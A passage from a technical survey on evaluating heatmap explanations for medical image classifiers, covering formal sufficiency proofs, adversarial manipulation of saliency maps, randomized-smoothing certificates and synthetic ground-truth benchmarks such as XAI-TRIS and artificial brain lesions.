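Three days is probably far too optimistic. CheXNet has 121 layers instead of seven, and queries become harder as more pixels are free to vary. The seven-layer network was also specially trained to be provably robust to small changes, which developers of medical classifiers don't usually attempt. On the other hand, Bassan and colleagues expect their method to improve as verifiers do, and a hospital auditing a few dozen X-rays could wait days for the results.

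Developers could make the problem easier by shrinking the X-ray to 28 × 28 pixels, so that each pixel stands for an 8 × 8 block of the original. But they would have to train a new classifier for these small images, and the proof would apply to that classifier rather than the one in clinical use. Alternatively, they could keep the full-size classifier and free pixels in blocks of 16 × 16. This would reduce the number of queries from 50,176 to 196, but each query would still involve the full network, and the proof could locate the evidence only to within a block.

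### A proof that points to the wrong evidence

Even with faster verifiers, sufficiency would still be a limited specification. A provably sufficient region can be a scanner marker, and a physician who took the proof as a sign of medical relevance would be badly misled.

A sufficient set can also contain suppressor variables. Suppose that, in the classifier that subtracts shoulder brightness from lung brightness, each patch may vary by up to 1.5 units around the earlier patient's values, $(2, 1)$. If only the lung stays fixed, a brighter shoulder can push the score below zero. If only the shoulder stays fixed, a darker lung can do the same. The only minimal sufficient set therefore contains both patches. Because the shoulder has no association with pneumonia, this explanation violates the statistical association property (SAP), even though the proof is correct.

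The guarantee usually covers the predicted class but not its probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the probability of pneumonia could fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without violating the guarantee. Bassan and colleagues describe a version for numerical outputs that limits how much the output can change, which would suit a classifier whose probabilities doctors read. Neither version guarantees that the set of pixels would stay the same for a nearly identical image.

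The order of the pixels could even hide a shortcut from an auditor. Suppose the classifier that answers "pneumonia" for either a marker or an opacity is given an X-ray with both. If the deletion algorithm starts with the marker's pixels, it can free them all, because the opacity still fixes the answer. It then has to keep the opacity, so the auditor receives a proven explanation that omits the marker and that a radiologist would approve of.

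Ignatiev and colleagues suggest listing several minimal sets for the same image. This would eventually reveal the marker, but the number of such sets can be enormous. An auditor who already suspects the marker can instead take a healthy patient's X-ray, fix every pixel outside the corner where markers appear, and use the verifier to check whether any content in that corner changes the answer. This takes one query instead of 50,176, although a proof would cover only that X-ray.

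## Guarantees that a heatmap stays the same when the image barely changes

A verifier can prove that small changes to an image don't change the classifier's answer, but the heatmap might still change completely. Suppose a hospital saves the same chest X-ray twice with slightly different compression. The classifier returns a score of 0.88 both times, but the heatmap highlights the left lung in one copy and the right lung in the other. A radiologist who saw both heatmaps would have little reason to trust either.

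### Changing the heatmap without changing the prediction

A score with a tiny ripple in it can behave like this:

$$s(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.001\,\sin(1000\,x_2)$$

Pixel 2 can raise or lower the score by at most 0.001, so in practice only pixel 1 matters. The gradient is $(1, \cos(1000x_2))$. At $x_2 = 0$ it is $(1, 1)$, and the two pixels look equally important. If pixel 2 gets brighter by 0.0031, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white, the score stays the same but the gradient becomes $(1, -1)$. Both gradients are correct, because the slope for pixel 2 really has reversed. An unstable heatmap can therefore be faithful, but neither of these heatmaps shows which pixel the classifier depends on in practice.

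Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that one can redraw a heatmap almost at will. For a classifier $g$, an attribution method $h$ and an image $x$, they chose a target heatmap $h^t$ and searched for an altered image $x'$ that makes this sum small:

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the heatmap towards the target, and the second keeps the classifier's output from changing. The researchers tried this on six methods, including integrated gradients and relevance propagation, with 100 photographs for each. The classification never changed, the changes to the photographs were hard to see, and the heatmaps closely resembled their targets. In one example, the new heatmap showed text saying that someone had manipulated it.

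Their explanation is that a network's output surface bends sharply, partly because every ReLU neuron has a kink where it switches on. They replaced each ReLU with the smooth function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$ and proved that a smaller $\beta$ puts a tighter limit on how far the gradient's direction can turn. This largely restored the original heatmaps, though the heatmap then describes the smoothed network instead of the one that makes the diagnosis. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, still lists this sensitivity among the reasons to doubt heatmaps.

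### Do heatmaps change when, and only when, predictions do?

Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested seven attribution methods on two networks that look for five conditions in chest X-rays. For each of 202 test images, they searched for a small alteration that would flip the prediction without changing the heatmap, and another that would move the heatmap into a square in the top right corner without changing the prediction.

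Both searches succeeded. The first lowered the networks' AUC from 0.88 to 0.01, which means they almost always ranked healthy patients above sick ones. In one image, the predicted probability of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) fell from 67.1% to 2%. The heatmaps hardly changed, with an average structural similarity of at least 0.76, where 1 means identical. The second search left the AUC at 0.88, but the new heatmaps resembled the corner square (0.65 for Grad-CAM and at least 0.82 for the other methods) more than they resembled the original heatmaps (at most 0.51).

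Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a correlation between how much the prediction changes and how much the heatmap changes. The best method reached 0.25 in the first test and 0.12 in the second. They also fed altered images to a commercial prototype whose workings they couldn't see. Its AUC fell by 8.6%, while the similarity of its heatmaps stayed above 0.88.

These correlations describe a worst case, because the researchers searched for images on which either the prediction or the heatmap changes without the other, and ordinary scanner noise isn't selected to have this effect. It's also doubtful that a heatmap must change whenever the prediction does. The gradient of the two-pixel classifier from the first section is the same for every patient, so it would fail the first test even though it describes the classifier exactly. The second test is more convincing, because a heatmap that anyone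 can move into an empty corner of the image is an unreliable guide to the lungs.

Two radiologists, both co-authors, tried to pick out the altered image in 270 pairs and got 121 and 63 right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alterations are hard to spot. But guessing would give about 135 correct answers, and 63 is much too low to be chance. If the radiologists had to choose one image from every pair, the second probably did see a difference but mistook the altered image for the original.

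Retraining the network can also change the heatmap for the same image. Arun and colleagues compared eight heatmap methods on two public collections of chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). For most methods, heatmaps from separately trained networks agreed less than the outputs of separately trained networks designed to locate the abnormality. Some of that disagreement may accurately reflect differences between the networks, since two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

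### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a single result with a vote among results for many noisy copies of the image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, proved how far an image can move before such a vote on its class could change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, hold a separate vote for every pixel of a heatmap:

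1. Make 100 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
2. Compute a heatmap for each copy.
3. In each heatmap, mark the top $K$% of pixels as 1 and the rest as 0.
4. Colour a pixel as important if its share of 1s is clearly above a threshold $\tau$, and leave it white if its share of 0s is. Otherwise, paint it grey to show that there is no guarantee.

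Noise helps because it blurs out details like the ripple. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the positive and negative slopes of pixel 2 cancel almost perfectly, so the average gradient is approximately $(1, 0)$ at any starting point.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a certain pixel gets a 1 on a noisy copy of $x$. Changing the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so $p$ can't change much. It falls fastest when a flat boundary separates the copies that vote 1 from those that vote 0 and the image moves straight towards the 0 side. The problem then has only one dimension, with a bell curve sliding past a fixed point:

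$$p(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p(x)) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations, and $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The 1s keep their majority as long as the right-hand side is above one half. For a pixel whose share exceeds $\tau$, this holds for every change smaller than

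$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With the usual settings of Anani and colleagues, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, this gives $R = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$.

The derivation shows that a certified pixel can't switch from important to unimportant within this radius, but it could turn grey. A share of 76% could fall to about 52%, which is still a majority but below the threshold. The theorem as stated is slightly too strong, because it implies that the label can't change at all.

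A radius of 0.10 is also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows one pixel to change by 25 of the 255 steps between black and white, or 100 pixels by two and a half steps each. Saving a chest X-ray of 50,176 pixels in an ordinary image format rounds each pixel to the nearest step, which typically moves the image by about 0.25, so the guarantee wouldn't cover the two saved copies at the start of this section. The noise shifts a typical pixel by 38 steps, which might hide a faint opacity altogether. The certified heatmap describes how the classifier treats very noisy X-rays, and that could differ from how it treats the patient's actual X-ray.

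Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the certificate relies on the 100 copies and holds with 99.9% confidence. For a single pixel, at least 89 copies must agree to establish with that confidence that the true share is above 75%. More must agree for the confidence to cover all pixels together.

Anani and colleagues certified 12 methods on five networks, using 100 photographs. When they computed heatmaps at the pixel level, integrated gradients and most other gradient methods had almost no certified pixels. Relevance propagation and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, did much better.

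### Guarantees about rankings

The pixel-level certificates build on Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, who guarantee how many of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$. They also average over noisy copies, and their proof applies the inequality above twice, because the higher pixel may fall while the lower one rises. If $\bar h_i$ and $\bar h_j$ are the averaged scores of two pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, pixel $i$ stays ahead for every change up to size $\rho$ if

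$$\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar h_j) \;\ge\; \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}$$

For scores of 0.90 and 0.60, the left side is $1.28 - 0.25 = 1.03$, so with $\sigma = 0.15$ the order is guaranteed up to $\rho = 0.077$. To guarantee that 80 of the top 100 pixels stay there, one compares the 80th pixel with the 120th, because if more than 20 new pixels entered the top 100, at least one from below 120th place would have to overtake a pixel from the top 80.

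The theorem's guarantee is certain for exact averages, but estimating them by sampling takes a lot of computation. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph and 95% confidence, 50 noisy copies leave an error of up to 0.395 in each score, which is too large for a useful guarantee. With 8,192 copies, the error falls to 0.031. Even then, averaging ordinary gradients gave no useful guarantee, so Levine and colleagues had to convert each heatmap to 0s and 1s before averaging. They also found that training a digit classifier to resist attacks on its predictions hardly protected its heatmaps. Under attack, 58.5% of the top pixels stayed in place, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training.

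### Guarantees about uncovering more of the image

Uncovering a few more pixels can undo a ReX explanation. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) shows a similar effect with a pneumonia classifier. When an X-ray was masked except for the quarter with the highest Shapley values, uncovering one more patch of 28 × 28 pixels changed the classifier's confidence considerably. The paper's guarantee applies to the prediction in this situation, not to whether the heatmap stays the same.

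Their method blacks out patches at random instead of adding noise. Each patch stays visible with probability $\lambda$, and the smoothed classifier returns the average class probabilities over many such masks. Uncovering one more patch matters only for the share $\lambda$ of masks that leave it visible, so it can't change any average probability by more than $\lambda$. If $g_A$ is the probability of the leading class and $g_B$ that of the runner-up, the leader keeps its place when one uncovers fewer than

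$$r = \frac{g_A - g_B}{2\lambda}$$

patches. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\lambda = 1/8$, $r$ is 3.2, so any three patches are safe. With $\lambda = 1/2$ it is 0.8, which guarantees nothing.

This guarantee involves no sampling error, because the average is computed exactly over a fixed cycle of 64 masks, which takes 64 runs of the classifier. Xue and colleagues can use a fixed cycle because the proof doesn't require the patches to appear independently. Each patch is visible in exactly a fraction $\lambda$ of the masks. The larger drawback is lower accuracy, because at $\lambda = 1/8$ the classifier receives only an eighth of the image at a time. The hospital would also have to use the smoothed classifier for its diagnoses, since the proof doesn't apply to the original.

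Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, keep the original classifier and estimate how often its answer survives. Their stability rate is the share of all ways of uncovering up to $r$ more patches that leave the class unchanged. One draws $N$ of these at random and counts. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

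$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating the stability rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 runs, regardless of the size of the network. On photographs, explanations from LIME and Shapley values had higher stability rates than those from gradient methods.

An explanation can have a high stability rate even when a rare addition to it changes the diagnosis. Jin and colleagues divide an image into 196 patches and keep 49 as the explanation. Suppose one of the other 147 contains a scanner marker that flips the diagnosis when uncovered. If at most one patch is uncovered, the stability rate, or share of additions that leave the class unchanged, is 99.3%. By their formula, if 59 randomly drawn additions all leave the class unchanged, one can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of additions change it. In this example, 59 draws would miss the marker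 about two times in three. For single patches, it is better to try all 147. Testing every combination of up to ten patches is not feasible, because there are about $10^{15}$ of them.

| Guarantee | What can't change | How certain | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | a stated number of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$ | with a chosen probability, such as 95% | 8,192 heatmaps |
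| Xue and colleagues | the smoothed classifier's answer when a few more patches appear | certain | 64 classifier runs |
| Jin and colleagues | nothing for any one addition, but the answer survives a stated share of them | 95% for an error of 5 points | 738 classifier runs |
| Anani and colleagues | a certified pixel can't switch between important and unimportant | 99.9% | 100 heatmaps |

### A fixed blob is perfectly stable

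An attribution method that ignored the classifier and drew the same blob in the middle of every X-ray would get a perfect certificate from either of the methods that certify heatmaps, because every vote about its pixels would be unanimous. The guarantees about uncovering patches do involve the classifier, so the blob could fail them. But as Xue and colleagues point out, an explanation that highlights the whole image passes trivially.

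Anani and colleagues found something close to the blob in practice. At the last layer of one network, the plain gradient produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image, and its share of certified pixels was among the highest. They then joined four photographs into one picture and checked whether the certified pixels lay in the photograph that showed the named class. For the grid pattern, the result was no better than chance.

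Stability doesn't stop a heatmap from highlighting suppressor variables either. In the classifier that subtracts shoulder brightness from lung brightness, the shoulder is the suppressor, and it has the larger gradient in every X-ray, even after averaging over noisy copies. A heatmap that ranks the two patches by gradient size will therefore put the shoulder first, however much the image changes.

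## Artificial images in which the informative pixels are known

Researchers can check whether a heatmap is correct only if they know which pixels in the image are informative. Nobody knows this for a chest X-ray, because a disease can leave traces that no radiologist has noticed. Researchers therefore build ground-truth image sets, in which a program sets the values of chosen pixels according to the class and fills the rest with a background unrelated to the class.

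### Tetris pieces on noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built such images from tetrominoes, the four-block shapes of the game Tetris. The main version has 64 × 64 pixels. The program usually adds a shape to a background:

$$x = \alpha\, R(H(a)) + (1-\alpha)\, G(\eta)$$

The mask $a$ is 1 in the pixels of the shape and 0 elsewhere. $H$ slightly blurs the shape's edges, and $R$ can move and rotate the shape. The background starts as random noise $\eta$, which $G$ can smooth. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the shape stands out. The ground truth is the set of pixels where $R(H(a))$ isn't zero.

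There are four problems. In the linear problem, images of one class have a T near the top left corner and images of the other have an L near the bottom right, so a weighted sum of pixel values can separate the classes. The ground truth covers both places in every image, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L.

The multiplicative problem uses the same two places, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it:

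$$x = \big(1 - \alpha\, R(H(a))\big)\, G(\eta)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the noise inside the shape is half as strong but still averages zero. A weighted sum of pixels therefore has the same average in both classes, so a good classifier has to respond to the strength of the noise. In the third problem, a smaller T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.

The fourth is an XOR problem. Every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. The T and the L are each bright in half the images of each class, so no single pixel is associated with the label. A heatmap that marked the shapes would violate the statistical association property (SAP) applied one feature at a time, as in the example of the mirrored X-rays. The ground truth in XAI-TRIS is therefore the set of pixels that the program changed to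 encode the class, which is not quite the same criterion as the SAP.

Each problem has three backgrounds, which makes twelve image sets. The white background is independent noise in every pixel, the correlated background is the same noise after smoothing, and the third is a photograph from ImageNet, a large public image collection.

Smoothing creates suppressor variables. Suppose $G$ replaces each noise value with the average of itself and its neighbours to the left and right. Two adjacent pixels then share two of their three noise values, so their correlation is 2/3. A pixel just outside the T contains no information about the class, but a classifier can remove 4/9 of the noise variance in the pixel just inside by subtracting 2/3 of the outside pixel's value. The most useful suppressors form a rim around the shape. Images with white noise have no suppressors, because the noise outside the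 shape is independent of the noise inside it.

The exact amount of suppression in such a background is hard to determine. The earlier linear image set by Wilming, Budding and colleagues gives more control over this. Its images have 8 × 8 pixels, with two blobs on the left that indicate the class and two along the top whose brightness is unrelated to the class. The two patterns overlap in the top left corner. The top right blob is a pure suppressor, because the classifier can use its brightness to determine how much to subtract from that corner.

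### Four scores on a small grid

Let $F$ be the ground truth with $k$ pixels, $s_i$ the size of pixel $i$'s score in the heatmap, and $H$ the $k$ pixels with the highest scores, leaving out any that score zero. Four common measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap F|}{k}, \qquad \text{intersection over union} = \frac{|H \cap F|}{|H \cup F|}$$

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}, \qquad \text{earth mover's score} = 1 - \frac{OT(s, F)}{\delta_{\max}}$$

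For the last one, the heatmap and the ground truth are scaled to the same total. $OT$ is the least work (mass times distance) needed to turn one into the other, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the distance between opposite corners of the image. Clark and colleagues use all of these except intersection over union. When $H$ and $F$ have the same size, intersection over union equals $p/(2-p)$ for a precision of $p$, so the two always rank heatmaps in the same order.

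Take a grid of 4 × 4 pixels with a T in the top left:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

One heatmap gives equal scores to three of the T's four pixels and to the pixel directly below the fourth, the top left one. A quarter of the mass has to move by one pixel, and opposite corners of the image are 4.24 pixels apart, so the earth mover's score is $1 - 0.25/4.24 = 0.94$. The table compares this heatmap with four others. In the last row, precision and intersection over union are averages over random choices among the tied pixels.

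| Heatmap | Precision | Intersection over union | Mass accuracy | Earth mover's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three T pixels and a neighbour of the missing one | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Three T pixels and the bottom right corner | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Every pixel, with the T twice as strong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Only the middle pixel of the T's bar | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
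| Every pixel equally | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

The uniform heatmap contains no information but still gets an earth mover's score of 0.66, so a score that looks high means little without a baseline. The measures also differ in how much they penalize heatmaps for highlighting suppressors. If a heatmap spills onto the rim around a shape, its earth mover's score drops very little because the mass only has to move a pixel or two, but mass accuracy counts all the mass on the rim as wrong.

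Precision isn't comparable between problems either. In the linear problem, the two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before blurring, so a random heatmap has a precision of about 12.5%. The smaller shape in the third problem covers 64 pixels, so a random heatmap's precision there is about 1.6%.

### Edge filters and random maps as competitors

Clark and colleagues applied up to 16 attribution methods to a linear model, a simple neural network and a convolutional one. They compared these methods with random heatmaps and edge detectors, which don't use the classifier at all. Popular attribution methods often failed to do significantly better than these baselines. Heatmaps also differed widely between networks of similar accuracy, even though the informative pixels were the same.

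One of the edge detectors is the Laplace filter, which adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. How well it should do depends a lot on the background. White noise is full of edges, and when its standard deviation is 1, the filter's response to it has a standard deviation of about 4.5. Smoothing the noise with a Gaussian filter two pixels wide and scaling it back to a standard deviation of 1 reduces that response to about 0.34, so the same shape stands out roughly 13 times more clearly. An edge filter should therefore be hard to beat on smooth backgrounds and easy to beat on white noise.

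This fits the earlier result for PatternLocal, which edge detectors matched or beat on images where the shapes' positions varied and the noise was smooth. An attribution method that can't beat an edge detector on such images might still describe the network, but a user could find the informative pixels at least as well with the edge detector.

A benchmark of this kind covers only the methods its designers chose. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype web platform where anyone can submit the code of a new method. Users download training images and a trained network, and the platform runs their method on withheld test images and posts the scores on a public leaderboard. Everyone explains the same networks, so a high score can't come from training a better classifier. At the time, the prototype had been tested only on XAI-TRIS, and the linear blobs and a set of brain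 scans were to follow. Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, was to host the platform.

### Watermarked cats and dogs

In their watermark study, published in February 2026, Clark and colleagues gave up some control to use images more realistic than shapes on noise. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, scaled to 128 × 128 pixels. The watermark was a pale translucent logo with text that covered about 12% of the image. In the three training sets described earlier, it was a clue to the class, equally common in both classes, or absent.

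Clark and colleagues trained 25 convolutional networks on each set. Networks of the first kind clearly used the watermark, since their AUC dropped from 0.92 to 0.79. The researchers then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and explained both with five methods: integrated gradients, two versions of relevance propagation, Gradient SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values based on gradients) and deconvolution (a relative of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network). They did not test Grad-CAM, which many medical papers use.

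Their measure is the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels divided by the average over the whole image, so 1 means that the area is no more important than any other. For cats with a watermark, the averages were:

| Method | Watermark was a clue in training | On half of each class | Never seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
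| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Relevance propagation ($\varepsilon$) | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Relevance propagation ($\alpha\beta$) | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter (no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between about 1.0 and 1.25 for every kind of network. The scores in the first column are only slightly higher than those in the second, and well below those in the third. If a bright watermark in a heatmap showed that the network had learned to use it, the scores in the first column should be far higher than those in the other two.

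This pattern explains the shares of variation ($R^2$) given earlier. The watermark's presence in the test image accounts for 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method, and its role in training accounts for at most 3%. The figure for training compares only the first two kinds of network. With the third kind included, it rises to 8% to 31%, but the direction of the effect would mislead an auditor, because the watermark received the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

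### How far the watermark result goes

The 3% figure slightly understates the importance of training, because the calculation pools images with and without the watermark, and the large difference between these two groups inflates the total variation. If we recalculate it for the watermarked images alone, using the means and standard errors that Clark and colleagues report, the watermark's role in training accounts for roughly 10% to 20% of the variation.

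That is still not much use to someone looking at a single heatmap. If the scores are normally distributed, then with integrated gradients a watermarked cat scores higher with the first kind of network than another watermarked cat does with the second kind about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores are also averages over five networks, so scores from a single network would presumably be noisier.

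The study's use of absolute scores is a more serious limit. Suppose two watermark pixels score $+0.5$ and $+0.5$ for "dog" in one network, and $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ in another. The absolute scores are identical, but in the first network the watermark counts as evidence for a dog, and in the second the two pixels cancel. A network that had learned the shortcut might well show the first pattern, and one that was subtracting the watermark from the fur behind it might show the second. Signed heatmaps might therefore have separated the networks better. The study's result applies to people who conclude from a bright patch that the network relies on what is there, which is how most people read a heatmap.

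A defender of the methods could also argue that the heatmaps in the third column are right. A network trained without watermarks hasn't learned to discount them, so a watermark may change its score more. Clark and colleagues report how the watermark affected AUC, but the direct check would be to measure how much it changed each network's score on each photograph. If the scores of the networks in the third column changed the most, their heatmaps were faithful, though no better at exposing a shortcut.

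In another experiment, which is harder to explain away, the researchers inverted the encoding, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained new networks. The photographs contained the same information, and the networks were as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and the $\varepsilon$ version of relevance propagation, the watermark's area now scored lower with the watermark than without it. The same happened with integrated gradients for two of the three kinds of network. Deconvolution and the $\alpha\beta$ version of relevance propagation still scored the area higher with the watermark.

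Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that raw brightness values drive most of these methods. The reversal probably comes from the baseline, because the methods that reversed multiply something like a slope by the pixel's distance from zero. If the slope has a size of 1 and the watermark brightens a pixel from 0.4 to 0.9, the score also rises from 0.4 to 0.9. In the inverted encoding, the pixel and its score both fall from 0.6 to 0.1. The word "salience" in the study's title therefore seems to cover at least two things: a response to edges in some methods, and distance from an arbitrary zero in others.

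A companion experiment supports the same conclusion. It used 30,000 photographs of animals or vehicles and manipulated the lightness of the whole image. When darkness was a clue for "animal" and brightness for "vehicle", networks reached an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 once the clue was removed. Yet the share of importance that four of the five methods gave to lightness rose and fell with the brightness of the test image, whatever the network had learned. The fifth method, deconvolution, behaved as desired. It gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened images, but only for the networks that had learned the clue.

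None of these photographs was medical, and all the networks were small convolutional ones. Printed markers on X-rays are bright letters with sharp edges, much like the watermark, so the result probably carries over to them better than to a faint opacity. Extending it to Grad-CAM or LIME would be rash, because Grad-CAM's coarse grid can't trace the edges of letters, and LIME works differently, by hiding patches of the image and measuring how the output changes. Clark and colleagues also did not control for the cats and dogs themselves, and concede that the animals may have scored as high as the watermark in some images. They suggest that brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a heatmap may highlight them because of their contrast.

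### Does the network use the pixels it was meant to use?

The standard objection to all image sets of this kind is that knowing which pixels are informative doesn't establish which pixels a trained network uses. The network could rely on only a few of the informative pixels, or on uninformative ones, and a heatmap that showed this faithfully would get a bad score. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same point about networks that classify graphs, arguing that it is incorrect to compare a network's explanation with the ground truth if the network doesn't rely on that ground truth.

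*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes how this can happen, citing work by Faber and colleagues. A network trained to tell pattern A from pattern B can learn to detect only B and answer "A" by default. No explanation method will find A in such a network, because the network doesn't use A. In the linear problem of XAI-TRIS, a network could likewise detect only the T in the top left corner and not use the L. A perfect heatmap of that network would cover half of the ground truth and have a precision of 0.5.

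Clark and colleagues address this problem in XAI-TRIS. They write that a model which uses only a subset of the informative pixels "must be considered equally correct", and they use mass accuracy to account for this. The one-pixel heatmap in the table above gets the maximum score on that measure. They also score only networks that reach a minimum accuracy, and only images that the network classifies correctly. This excludes heatmaps from networks that never learned the task, such as a linear model on the XOR problem.

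High accuracy can do more than that if the images are noisy enough. Suppose a shape of 256 pixels is either present or absent on white noise, and brightens each of its pixels by 0.2 standard deviations. The best possible classifier that uses only $n$ of these pixels is right with probability

$$\Phi(0.1\sqrt{n})$$

where $\Phi$ is the bell-curve function from the previous section. With all 256 pixels that is 95%, and with 64 it is 79%. A network that is right 90% of the time must therefore use at least 165 of them. If the shape brightened its pixels by four standard deviations, a single pixel would be enough for 98%, and accuracy would reveal almost nothing about which pixels the network uses.

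Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, rely on accuracy in this second, weaker situation. They paste circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test scenes don't occur in training. Networks reach about 99% accuracy, where guessing would give 17%, so they must be using the shapes, but they may not use every pixel of a shape. A network might recognise a filled square from its corners and a spot in the middle, while the ground truth would still include the whole square.

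The other half of the objection is that the network may use pixels outside the shape. If the background is independent of the class, these pixels can only be suppressors, apart from accidents of training. Clark and colleagues would like networks to learn only the intended pattern, but admit that in practice they use suppressors too. However, their evidence for this comes from the heatmaps being tested. It would be better to replace the background outside the shape with a new one and see whether accuracy drops, although the seam this creates could also lower accuracy.

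No image set can settle whether a heatmap that marks a suppressor is wrong, because that depends on whether explanations should be true to the model or satisfy the SAP. White-noise backgrounds avoid this dispute. In them, a pixel outside the shape neither carries information nor helps to cancel noise, so it should be blank by either standard. If a method does badly on white noise, and the network's accuracy shows that it uses most of the shape, suppressors can't explain the failure. If the method does well on white noise but badly on smooth noise, suppressors are the likely cause. The XOR problem also helps, because a network that ignores either shape can't beat chance.

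The surest way to know what a network computes is to build it by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each of its artificial tables of data with a handcrafted model of perfect accuracy, so its designers know both where the information is and what the model computes. They justify this by the *Rashomon effect*, which is that many different models can fit the same data equally well. The drawback is that handcrafted models are simple, and a method that explains them correctly may still fail on the complicated weights that training produces.

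One can also keep the trained network and measure which parts of an image it uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) changes parts of an image one after another, records how the prediction responds, and takes these responses as the ground truth. The standard now comes from the network itself, which removes the objection but also changes what the test measures. If the network subtracts the rim around a T, changing the rim changes the prediction, so a heatmap that marks the rim is correct by this standard but wrong by that of XAI-TRIS.

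## Medical images with lesions or artefacts inserted at known places

Tests on Tetris shapes and pet photographs don't show how well an attribution method would work on a patient's scan. For a more realistic test, researchers insert a lesion or an artefact at a chosen place in a medical image, so they still know where the evidence is. The four kinds of image set below differ in how much of the image is real. Knowing where something was inserted doesn't always tell researchers which pixels are informative.

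### Artificial lesions on healthy brain scans

Budding and co-workers worked with artificial lesions on brain MRI in 2021, and Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, published a benchmark of such images with open code. The backgrounds are slices of 270 × 270 pixels from brain scans of 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. The lesions imitate white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that accompany ageing and some forms of dementia. A program makes them as follows:

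1. It fills a grid with random noise, blurs it, and turns every pixel black or white, which leaves white islands of many shapes.
2. It trims the islands and measures how compact each one is, using $C = 4\pi A/p^2$ for an island of area $A$ and perimeter $p$.
3. It keeps islands with $C > 0.8$ as regular lesions and those with $C < 0.4$ as irregular ones.
4. It softens their edges, places three to five lesions of one kind at random positions in the brain, and combines them with the slice by multiplying pixel values.

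A circle has a compactness of 1. A square has a compactness of 0.79, just below the threshold for a regular lesion. A strip six times as long as it is wide has a compactness of 0.38 and counts as irregular.

The classifier decides whether the lesions in a slice are regular or irregular. Oliveira and colleagues concede that this distinction has no physiological basis. They chose it because the more natural task, telling healthy brains from lesioned ones, has no obvious ground truth for the healthy images.

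Their printed formula for the ground truth mistakenly includes every pixel, because it selects those whose lesion value differs from 1 or from 0, and no number equals both. Clark and colleagues, who describe the same kind of images for the EXACT platform, define the ground truth as the pixels where the lesion mask isn't zero, which must be the intended definition.

Even the corrected version may include too much. Both classes have bright lesions, so the brightness in the middle of a lesion does little to distinguish them, and most of the information is in the outline. In a round lesion with a radius of 6 pixels, the outermost ring contains about 31% of the area. A network could solve the task from the rings alone, and a heatmap that showed this perfectly would have a precision of about 0.3.

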